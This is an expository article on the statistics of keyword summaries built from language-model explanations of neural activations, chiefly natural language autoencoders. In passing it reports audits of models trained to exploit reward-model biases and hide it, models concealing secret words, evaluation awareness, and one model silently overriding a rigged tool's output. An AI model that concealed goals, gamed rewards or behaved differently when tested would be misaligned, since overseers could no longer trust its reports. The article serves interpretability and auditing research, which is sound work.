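# Statistical validity of keyword summaries drawn from sampled natural-language explanations

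## What keyword summaries of explanations are and why raw counts mislead

A keyword summary is a list or picture of the words that recur in a set of short texts. In recent artificial intelligence research, these texts are often explanations in which a language model describes a neural network's internal state, one of the network's learned features, or the way a system behaves. A researcher samples many such explanations, counts the words in them, and reports the frequent ones as characteristic of the thing described. These counts are easy to compute and read. But a word can be frequent either because it fits the thing described or because the model uses it to describe almost anything, and the raw count doesn't show which.

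### Activations, features and explanations

A language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. The network is a stack of layers, and at each position every layer produces a long list of numbers, called the activation at that layer and position. The activation holds what the model has computed about the text so far, in a form that no one can read directly.

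One way to describe these numbers in words is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features. Many features respond to something recognizable, but training does not name them, so someone has to work out what the passages that activate a feature have in common. A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to interpret by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gave this job to a language model. The model was shown 32-token snippets with the activating tokens highlighted and returned a short description, for example that a feature responds to words for positions in American football. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts the feature's direction directly into the explaining model's network at this stage,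 without using snippets, and the model then completes the stem "The target concept is:".

A model that writes such descriptions is an explainer. Like other language models, it generates text one token at a time, usually picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, sampling at temperature *T* picks that token with probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). *T* = 1 uses the model's own probabilities, lower values favor the likeliest tokens, and *T* = 0 by convention means always taking the top one. Each choice changes the probabilities for later tokens, so two explanations of the same activation can open with the same phrase and go on to name different things.

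### How a natural language autoencoder produces text

Much of the current interest in sampled explanations comes from the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted copies of the model under study.

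The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its input is a fixed prompt to describe a vector, in which the rescaled activation replaces the usual numerical representation of a placeholder token. The verbalizer then samples an explanation at temperature 1. The activation reconstructor turns that explanation back into an estimate of the original activation. It is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation, inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with a shift converts its state at the last token into the estimate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, describes the whole process as a round trip from activation to text and back.

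Training aims at a close match between the two ends of the trip. For an activation *h*, an explanation *z* and the reconstruction AR(*z*), the reconstruction loss is the squared distance ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², averaged over many activations and sampled explanations. The size of this number depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

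FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that returns the mean regardless of the text scores 0, and one that recovers the activation perfectly scores 1.

An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The Anthropic team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's end, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. The style of these summaries persists in the finished verbalizer and is one source of its stock phrases. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the joint training that followed, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the sampled explanations. The verbalizer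 learns by reinforcement learning, which makes an explanation more likely if it led to a better reconstruction, while a penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. Text can contain that information and still describe the activation wrongly.

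### Why researchers count across explanations

Individual explanations contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check what the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 asserted about its input texts. According to a post on the AI Alignment Forum, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of assertions about themes passed this check, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The same post describes warm-starting an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on deliberately false summaries. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA (an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70), but 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

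NLA explanations mostly preserve the gist. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's explanations, replaced each with a false alternative, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The test has low sensitivity, so 2% is a lower bound, but a second check supports the same conclusion, since reconstruction survived paraphrase and collapsed once the content words were masked. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a reader can learn from the explanations, on a scale from 0 (no better than with shuffled evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking). Automated readers scored 58 to 74% at recognizing which conversation an explanation of a Qwen activation came from. A language-model judge that used the explanations to pick the true account of a conversation from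 close false versions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. Given the conversation itself, the same judge scored 92 to 100%.

If themes are more reliable than details, it makes sense to look for what many explanations have in common, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise. They read explanations for themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several tokens, because they found that recurring claims are more often true.

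There is also too much text for anyone to read. The NLAs for Claude models generate around 500 tokens for each activation, and a long transcript has thousands of positions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4,705,657 explanations averaging 130 tokens each, or over 600 million tokens in total. The transcripts involved attacks on models or concealment by models. On three of the four datasets, between 1.3% and 30% of the explanations were related to the threat under audit.

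Several studies have handled the volume of explanations by matching words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, sampled four explanations per vector at temperature 0.7 and computed a "hit rate", the share of explanations that contain at least one word from a target list. For a one-word list, this is the word's mention rate. They knew in advance which words to look for, but someone making a keyword summary usually doesn't and has to find them from the counts.

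### Background and signal

Let *m* be a word's mention rate, the share of an item's explanations that contain the word. A background share *b* of the explanations would contain it even if the item were absent. The remainder, *s* = *m* − *b*, is what the item adds.

*m* = *b* + *s*

A raw count gives only the mention rate, *m*. A mention rate of 30% could come from a word with a background frequency of 30% and no signal, or from a word with a background frequency of 1% and a strong signal.

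The blog post *some observations about nla explanations* is based on 40,000 explanations from the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B, half for random tokens in chats and half for random tokens in other text. The word "Structured" began 80% of the chat explanations and 7% of the others. A keyword summary of the explanations for a conversation about beekeeping would therefore have "structured" at or near the top, as would a summary for a conversation about tax law. The word's *s* is about zero when measured against other chats, but when measured against text in general, the word gives some evidence that the text is a chat. The appropriate background frequency therefore depends on the question being asked.

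The best examples of a rare and specific word come from Taboo organisms, which are copies of an open model fine-tuned to hint at a hidden word without ever saying it. Torrielli and colleagues tested twelve of them, whose hidden words were "moon", "ship" or "snow", on prompts that contained none of the three. An organism's own word appeared in the explanations at 12 to 25% of positions, and another organism's word at 2.8% at most. Here *s* is at least nine percentage points, and the difference has to come from the models because the text was identical. But a list ordered by raw frequency puts a word at 12% far below one at 80%.

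The sum also hides the fact that a word with a high background frequency has less room to rise. Suppose an item prompts a word in a quarter of the explanations that would otherwise have lacked it, so that *s* = (1 − *b*)/4. A word with a background frequency of 80% then rises to 85%, and a word with a background frequency of 1% rises to about 26%. The item affects both words equally by this measure, yet the first has a much higher raw count, almost entirely because of its background frequency. The value of *s* can also be negative. In three of the four models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined, positions whose explanations named the secret word tended not to be the ones whose explanations mentioned hints or secrecy. The researchers suspect that a dominant concept crowds out the rest in such a short text.

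The same researchers ran into this problem with models fine-tuned on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An automated judge had to infer from NLA explanations what each model had learned, and was graded from 1 to 5. On the financial model it averaged 2.93, against 4.73 for a judge that used the activation oracle, a rival method that answers questions about activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that nearly all the NLA explanations opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", while only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, and then only in passing. The judge had mistaken the more frequent labels for the main finding. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain the low grades, since the NLA was also working on differences between two models' activations, which it had never seen in training.

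### Three questions for a reported word

A frequent word counts as a finding only after someone has checked whether it appears more often than in a suitable baseline, whether it would reappear in a new sample of explanations, and whether it means what it seems to mean.

A word can fail against the baseline even when it is the correct answer. The Taboo organisms of Blasi Núñez and colleagues included some that concealed "book" and "song". Explanations for these organisms named the words often, but explanations for the other organisms also contained "book" and, to a lesser degree, "song", so the high counts alone did not show success. By contrast, the correct language stood out when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the explanations for five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in foreign languages. The language of the eventual answer, such as Russian, appeared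 persistently and well before the answer began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

Whether a word would reappear in a new sample depends on the number of explanations. With four independent samples, a word whose true mention rate is 20% is missing from all of them 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A word with a true rate of 3% appears at least once 11% of the time, and an explainer's vocabulary contains many words that rare. A second set of four explanations of the same activation can therefore produce a noticeably different list.

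A word can beat the baseline in every new sample and still mislead readers about what its frequency shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grading model to search NLA explanations for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested when it does not say so. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, where testing was the topic. Flags were more common on genuine tests. They rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward a representation of being tested, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that activations encoding only a prompt's artificial feel or a benchmark's formatting would produce the same pattern.

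## Deciding what is claimed and what to count

The word "Russian" recurred in the NLA explanations for the English prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. A researcher could report that the word is more common in these explanations than in others, that the model's activations carried information about Russian, or that the model believed the user was really a Russian speaker. The word counts alone support only the first claim.

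### From the explanations to the model

A difference between two sets of explanations is a fact about the texts, so it can hold even if the explanations are false. To establish it, a researcher needs a count in each set, a reference set that suits the question, and an estimate of the sampling error. This modest claim is often enough, for example to decide which of a thousand conversations to read first.

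Before claiming that a word reflects something in the activation, a researcher has to rule out that the explainer supplied it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer, as a full language model, can infer things that the activation does not encode. For example, it might detect vodka and add Russia by association. Torrielli and colleagues describe another common objection, called text inversion, that the explainer merely rewrites the text near the activation. A keyword summary would then list words from the input, which a researcher could count directly.

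In the Russian case, there was evidence against both readings. References to Russian appeared before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, which would explain the behavior.

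Reconstruction gives weaker support. The same researchers deleted single claims about the input text from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, true claims mattered more than false ones, but false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer from this ordering that the score depends on closeness to the activation, whether or not the claim is true. They imagine a state explained as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, so a false account of the state's purpose could score just as well. The researchers also didn't test deleting claims about what the model was doing. Keywords for subject matter, such as "sorry", are therefore better supported than keywords that assign a purpose, such as "deciding" or "suspects".

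A belief or disposition is a claim about how the model would behave, so the evidence has to come from changing the model's internal state and observing its behavior. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their standard. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". The experimenters replaced this feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have failed if the feature had not represented the state.

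Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests by editing explanations. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanations suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation around a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may just have made the model more likely to use that word. A second test avoided this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect.

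Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice of number. But a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a leaning toward a particular output would all respond to this edit in the same way. Further tests could rule out some of these possibilities. A belief about the reward should also affect the model's answer when someone asks which numbers earn a reward, whereas a leaning toward odd numbers should not.

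Where a word occurs can matter as much as how often it occurs. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A keyword summary of the whole transcript would list "deception" without its position, and a reader could easily take it as evidence of a plan.

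### Occurrences, explanations and activations

The simplest count is the total number of times a word occurs, but a single explanation can dominate it. The explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print for the couplet contains "rabbit" twelve times and "rabbits" once, because it repeatedly gives alternative endings for the rhyme.

Suppose a researcher has 50 activations with four explanations each, 200 explanations in all, and three words that each occur 12 times.

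| Word and where it occurs | Total occurrences | Mention rate | Share of activations with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit", 12 times in one explanation | 12 | 0.5% (1 of 200) | 2% (1 of 50) |
| "couplet", once in every explanation of three activations | 12 | 6% (12 of 200) | 6% (3 of 50) |
| "verse", once each for 12 activations | 12 | 6% (12 of 200) | 24% (12 of 50) |

The total doesn't distinguish these words. The mention rate shows that the count for "rabbit" comes from one repetitive text. Only the share of activations distinguishes "couplet", which the explainer produces every time for a few activations, from "verse", which it produces occasionally for many. Dividing the total by the number of words in the set would not help, because that corrects for the size of the set but not for repetition.

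The mention rate still depends on length, because a longer explanation has more chances to include any given word. If each word independently has a 0.1% chance of being "verse", a 100-word explanation contains it about 10% of the time and a 300-word explanation about 26%. Length can therefore distort a comparison between two explainers. For example, the fixed prompt for the Claude verbalizers specifies four or five snippets of text, while the one that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used with open models specifies two or three. A researcher can compare explanations of similar length or cut them all to a common length before counting.

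For most summaries, the mention rate is the best default, reported alongside the share of activations. Totals are mainly useful for describing the explainer's style.

### Hit rates and the any-of-*K* rule

Blasi Núñez and colleagues define two rates for a list of target words. For *N* activations with *K* explanations each, let *x<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if explanation *k* of activation *i* contains at least one target word, and 0 otherwise. In this notation the sample-level hit rate is

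HR = (1/*NK*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>*

and the any-of-*K* hit rate is

HR<sub>any</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*k*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>*

HR measures how often a single explanation contains a target word. HR<sub>any</sub> counts an activation as a hit if at least one of its *K* explanations contains the word, so it measures how often an auditor who reads all *K* would see it. HR<sub>any</sub> always lies between HR and *K* times HR. With *K* = 4 and an HR of 25%, HR<sub>any</sub> is 25% if a quarter of the activations produce the word in all four explanations, and 100% if every activation produces it in exactly one. Reporting both rates therefore gives some idea of how the mentions are spread across activations.

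The report should also state the settings. Blasi Núñez and colleagues replaced their usual four explanations with a single one at temperature 0 when they tested NLAs with further training, so readers can't compare the two sets of hit rates directly. *N* can also overstate the number of distinct activations. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations before the user's prompt are the same whatever the user writes. At those positions, the 20 prompts in the secret-word experiments gave repeated samples from a single activation difference, and most hit rates were close to 0% or 100%.

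The any-of-*K* rule raises the rate for background words as well. If a word has background frequency *b* and the samples are independent, all *K* explanations lack it with probability (1 − *b*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one mention is therefore

1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If a word appears in 2% of explanations and the explanations are independent, it will appear in at least one of four explanations 7.8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴) and in at least one of 50 explanations 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Suppose someone counts the target conversations in which the word appears in any of 50 explanations, but counts single explanations in the reference set. They would compare 64% with 2% and see a 32-fold excess, even though the word is equally common in both sets.

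The reference set therefore needs the same number of samples and positions and the same temperature. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this when they checked how often a model's explanations named another model's secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in at least one of four explanations 40% of the time when it was not the secret word. If the samples were independent, that would correspond to a mention rate of about 12% per explanation. But explanations of one activation tend to share vocabulary, so mentions cluster, and counting a mention in any of *K* explanations inflates the rate less than it would with independent samples. Measuring the any-of-*K* rate in the reference set is therefore safer than calculating it.

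Applying the same rule to both sets does not help once both rates approach 100%. If a word appears in 30% of single explanations in the target set and 10% in the reference set, the difference is clear. Under an any-of-50 rule, the rates become practically 100% and 99.5%. A large *K* helps find rare words but hides differences between common ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues label a transcript evaluation-aware if a grader flags any of 50 explanations. They call this rule arbitrary and advise using the results only to compare conditions.

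### What counts as a match

Each of these rates depends on a rule for deciding whether an explanation contains the word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ignore capitals and require a single target word to appear as a whole word, so "dance" does not match "dancer". If they had matched substrings, the secret word "ship" would also have matched "relationship", and "rock" would have matched "rocket". But whole-word matching misses "ships" and "rocks", which a reader would probably want to count.

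A stemmer, a program that cuts words down to a common stem, groups such forms automatically, but it can also group words with different meanings. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces "general", "generic" and "generate" to the same stem, and all three could easily appear in explanations of chat text. When the target words are known in advance, a short, hand-checked list of forms is often better.

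Hand-written patterns can also miss intended words and match unintended ones. To detect talk of concealment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a list of patterns written by Claude Opus 5.5, including "hint", "reveal" and "secret". The pattern for "hint" does not match "hints", the one for "secret" also matches "secretary", and the one for "can't say" does not match "cannot say". The list would also flag the couplet explanation, because it describes the joke as having a "humorous reveal". The researchers advise caution with results from this list, noting that word matching misses paraphrases and counts incidental mentions, which they controlled for only with the secret words.

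A word search can't handle synonyms or words with several senses. In excerpts from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on evaluation awareness, "careful evaluation of multiple sources" does not count as awareness of a test, while "Consistent with swebench task format" does, because SWE-bench is a benchmark. A search for "evaluation" would wrongly count the first and miss the second. The researchers used a language model as a grader, and its grades matched their own judgments on 97% of 186 explanations. Such a grader takes more compute than a word search and needs its own checks, but it is the better choice when the claim concerns a concept that has many names.

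Negation can make a keyword count too high or too low. "No sign of deception" adds to the count for "deception". Many programs also begin by deleting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "to"), and their lists often include "not". "Not allowed to" then becomes "allowed", and a pattern meant to detect a prohibition no longer matches. Someone who cares about negated mentions can count them separately, or at least read a sample of matches to see how common they are.

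NLA explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. To see what the explainer adds, a researcher can mark every word that also occurs in the input and count those words separately. Deleting only exact quotations is not enough, because explanations also contain made-up ones. The couplet explanation quotes the text as "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", but the prompt reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A filter for exact quotations would leave the made-up line in, and the line would add to the count for "carrot".

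Formatting also affects the counts. The explanations have topic headings in bold, and a program that splits text only at spaces will treat "rabbit", "rabbit," and the same word between asterisks as three different words. It will also keep "Limerick/poem" as one word. Stripping the punctuation solves most of this, but whether to count the headings is a separate decision. They mostly name a genre or format, so including them moves those labels up the list, while dropping them may lose the only mention of a topic. Counting headings and body text separately avoids both problems.

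### A spike in the reward-model terms

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They applied an NLA to nine prompts, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and counted terms related to this behavior at successive stages of the NLA's training. Mentions generally increased, but they spiked around the midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain the spike, but they suspect that the string matching was noisy or that an NLA's ability to recover any one concept doesn't improve steadily.

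The string-matching explanation is plausible. Writing quality fell as NLA training went on, so a fixed list may have fitted the wording of some stages better than others. The list was also narrow. NLAs trained at a later layer did not produce reward-model terms, but they often mentioned specific biases of the same model, which the list would have missed, giving a count of zero.

Even a correct count could have risen because the explainer changed. In one training setup that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried, words about concealment rose to nearly 100% at almost all positions, and the NLA described a guessing game regardless of its input. A researcher who finds a spike like the one in the reward-model terms can read the explanations behind it, recount with a second keyword list, and run the same NLA checkpoints on a model without the hidden behavior. If the spike appears there too, it comes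 from the explainer.

### Fixing the rules before counting

Social scientists face similar choices in preprocessing, the steps that turn raw text into units for counting. In *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, Denny and Spirling (2018) examined these steps for methods that look for patterns without labeled examples, as a keyword summary does when no one has chosen the words in advance. They found that preprocessing decisions profoundly affected the results of real models on real data. They argue that theory is usually too vague to settle which words to keep, and that advice from work with labeled examples does not necessarily carry over. They provide a procedure and software for examining how sensitive findings are to preprocessing choices.

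Other fields have met the same difficulty. *The Nuts and Bolts of Party Congress Research* notes that stemming and removing stop words and rare words are uncontroversial in computer science and linguistics, but that their effects on models that place political texts on a scale are less clear. According to *Text Preprocessing for Text Mining in Organizational Research*, preprocessing affects statistical power, the validity of conclusions, and whether an analysis captures the content of language or its style. Earlier recommendations on preprocessing were inconsistent.

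None of this research concerns explanations written by language models, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Keyword lists are probably at least as sensitive, though, because the words themselves are the result. If "reward", "rewards" and "rewarded" each appear in a different 4% of the explanations, each form may miss the list's cutoff, but counted as one word they have a mention rate of 12% and may rank near the top.

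Six yes-or-no choices, such as how to handle stemming, headings and quotations, produce 64 possible versions of a summary. Someone who has seen the counts can unintentionally choose the version that favors the expected word. It is better to write the rules on a small pilot set of explanations, fix them together with the unit of counting and the value of *K*, and only then count the remaining explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed a similar order when grading automated auditors' reports. They adjusted the grader until it matched their own judgments on 22 reports, then froze it and applied it to every run. After the main count, the researcher can rerun it under the other reasonable rules and report which words stay on the list. A word that appears under only one set of rules is weak evidence, however high it ranks there.

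## The explaining model's own vocabulary

A word can stay on the keyword list under every reasonable counting rule and still come from the explainer's own vocabulary. In an NLA, much of this background vocabulary comes from the texts the verbalizer first learned to imitate. Other explainers use words that language models favor in all their writing.

### The summaries behind the verbalizer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the warm-start summaries. They told it that a language model must predict what follows a snippet, and asked for the four or five features that matter most for that prediction rather than a plain summary. They suggested types of feature, including genre, register, syntactic constraints and repeated patterns, and required the last feature to describe the very end of the snippet. For a passage on Korean history, Opus noted a "formal historical chronicle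 style" and twice mentioned an established pattern, but words like "style" and "pattern" would fit almost any text.

The researchers write that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" to prepare the verbalizer for describing internal states. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they hoped to reduce by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, but they did not study the question carefully.

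The 40,000 explanations from the released Gemma verbalizer usually have three parts. The first names the kind of document and its topic, the second quotes some of the surrounding text and comments on it, and the third begins with "Final token" and describes the current token. This format probably comes from the prompt for the open models, which asked for two or three features, with the last one again about the end of the text. A raw word count of these explanations would put "final" and "token" near the top for almost any input.

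The opening word "Structured" is a less obvious case because it does depend on the input. It opens 80% of the explanations for chats and 7% of those for other texts, so in an even mix of the two, an explanation that opens with it comes from a chat about 92% of the time (80/87). But the tokens came from random positions in many unrelated conversations, where the model must have been computing very different things. One explanation begins "Structured list format with bullet points", which describes how chatbots tend to lay out their answers. The word therefore indicates the type of text and isn't evidence that the model was computing something about structure.

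This style survives because later training gives the verbalizer little reason to drop it. Šekrst and Geld point out that the penalty for drifting from the warm start trades reconstruction off against the initial writing style. If *r* is the reward for good reconstruction, β the weight of the penalty and π<sub>0</sub> the verbalizer's probabilities after the warm start, the best possible trade-off gives explanation *z* of activation *h* the probability

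π(*z* | *h*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*z* | *h*) · exp(*r*(*h*, *z*)/β)

Actual training only approximates this, but the formula implies that if two wordings lead to equally good reconstructions, their relative frequency stays the same as it was after the warm start. For example, if Claude used "establishes" more often than "sets up" and the reconstructor works equally well with both, the finished verbalizer will also use "establishes" more often.

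Reconstruction scores cannot show whether an explanation's words have their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï proves that every reconstruction score stays the same if the verbalizer consistently relabels its texts and the reconstructor reverses the relabeling. For example, if the verbalizer swapped "Russian" and "Spanish" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would not change, but a keyword summary would name the wrong language. Denamganaï looked for such private conventions by testing whether a reconstructor from another NLA could use the explanations equally well. It could for Qwen, but Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage in some tests. Gemma's explanations may therefore carry some information that an outside reader would miss.

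Other changes to the training also alter the vocabulary. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B, with warm-start summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but apparently because it became vaguer. For an announcement by a Korean language program, the ordinary NLA invented a connection to Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Both explanations contain "Korean", but the word "involving" appears twice in each of the two explanations printed from the second NLA and in neither of the two from the ordinary one. Limiting the extra reward to a short final phase made the explanations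 only slightly vaguer.

Another NLA received the activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A keyword summary from this version would contain many more words copied from the text. Although all these NLAs describe the same underlying model, a background frequency measured on one may not hold for another.

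### Starting from false summaries

One experiment tested how much an NLA's finished explanations depend on the summaries Claude writes for the warm start, by warm-starting an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false summaries. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and trained a control NLA in the same way on ordinary summaries. For the false summaries, they had Claude identify the important features of each snippet and then write something related but untrue. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

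After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.33 on the false summaries, compared with 0.61 on the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text, since no one knows the true description of the model's computation. The share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA with the false start, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the control even as reconstruction improved.

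One possible explanation is that a few correct words are enough for reconstruction. Even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last words correctly. In the Gemma explanations, removing the paragraph about the final token harmed reconstruction far more than removing the other two. A Qwen NLA that learned only from the final paragraphs of Claude's summaries still reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the control's 0.70. The experimenters also hypothesize that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

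A keyword summary of such explanations could be partly right. For a text about strength training, the NLA with the false start described a book on exercise programs, which was correct about exercise although there was no book. The same example suggests that stock phrases come from the warm start. The control introduced the last token with "Final token", while the NLA with the false start used "The fragment", a phrase that also appears in one of the false summaries by Claude that the experimenters printed. A single pair of explanations can't establish this, but it would be easy to count such phrases across many.

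Some habits did disappear in training. In another version, the experimenters ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it every time, and reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 iterations. They also had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 iterations and 0.6% within 200. At the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, neither with affection. The experimenters suspect that these words took up space in explanations limited to 150 tokens without improving the reconstruction.

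"Structured" probably survives training because it separates chats from other texts, which helps reconstruction slightly. "Final token" never varies, but it may help the reconstructor find the quotation that matters most. If this is right, training tends to remove the stock phrases that would be easiest to recognize, and many of those that remain change with the input, so a reader could easily mistake them for findings.

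In a later test, one experimenter warm-started an NLA on the last 64 tokens of each text instead of a summary. This NLA also reached an FVE of 0.67, although its explanations read like imitations of the original passage. For a text about paleo recipes, it produced what looked like an extract from a diet book. Word counts from these explanations would include few words like "style" and "pattern". The test was quick, and the experimenter was not very confident in the result.

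All these experiments used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produces far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the proportion of false statements does not carry over to larger models. The experiments do show that NLAs for the same model can reconstruct about equally well with very different vocabularies.

### Words that language models overuse

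A chatbot that writes feature descriptions without any special training still has favorite words. Such preferences have become visible in scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They adapted a method from research on excess mortality, which compares the deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they computed the share of abstracts that contained it in 2024 and compared this with a projection from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. The preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the expected share *q* as

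*q* = *p*<sub>2022</sub> + 2 · max(*p*<sub>2022</sub> − *p*<sub>2021</sub>, 0)

A word that appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022 therefore has an expected share of 1.6% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 share to keep the estimate of the excess conservative. The researchers then compared the observed and expected shares by their difference, which highlights common words, and by their ratio, which highlights rare ones.

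Kobak and colleagues found 454 words that appeared markedly more often than expected in 2024 abstracts, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Almost all the 2021 words related to the subject matter of the pandemic, such as "respiratory", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were stylistic, and two-thirds of those were verbs. The researchers concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Their method does not distinguish words written by a model from words people picked up from one, though they think the second effect is much smaller.

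In a follow-up, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, treated the literature as a mixture. If a share β of the papers had help from a language model, then

observed share = (1 − β) · *p*<sub>human</sub> + β · *p*<sub>LLM</sub>

where *p*<sub>human</sub> and *p*<sub>LLM</sub> are the word's shares in papers written without and with such help. Projection gives an estimate of *p*<sub>human</sub>, but no one can observe *p*<sub>LLM</sub> directly. Setting it to its maximum of 1 gives a lower bound for β. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the projection was 33%, so β was at least 25% (0.17/0.67). By combining many marker words, the researchers estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help by the end of 2025. The estimate depends on a projection that becomes less certain with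 each year.

Other researchers tried to measure *p*<sub>LLM</sub> by prompting popular chatbots to produce scientific text. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two such studies examined the same computer-science abstracts, but one estimated that 35% were written with a model's help and the other 18%. They attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. The same difficulty applies to explanations, since a model's word frequencies vary with the prompt.

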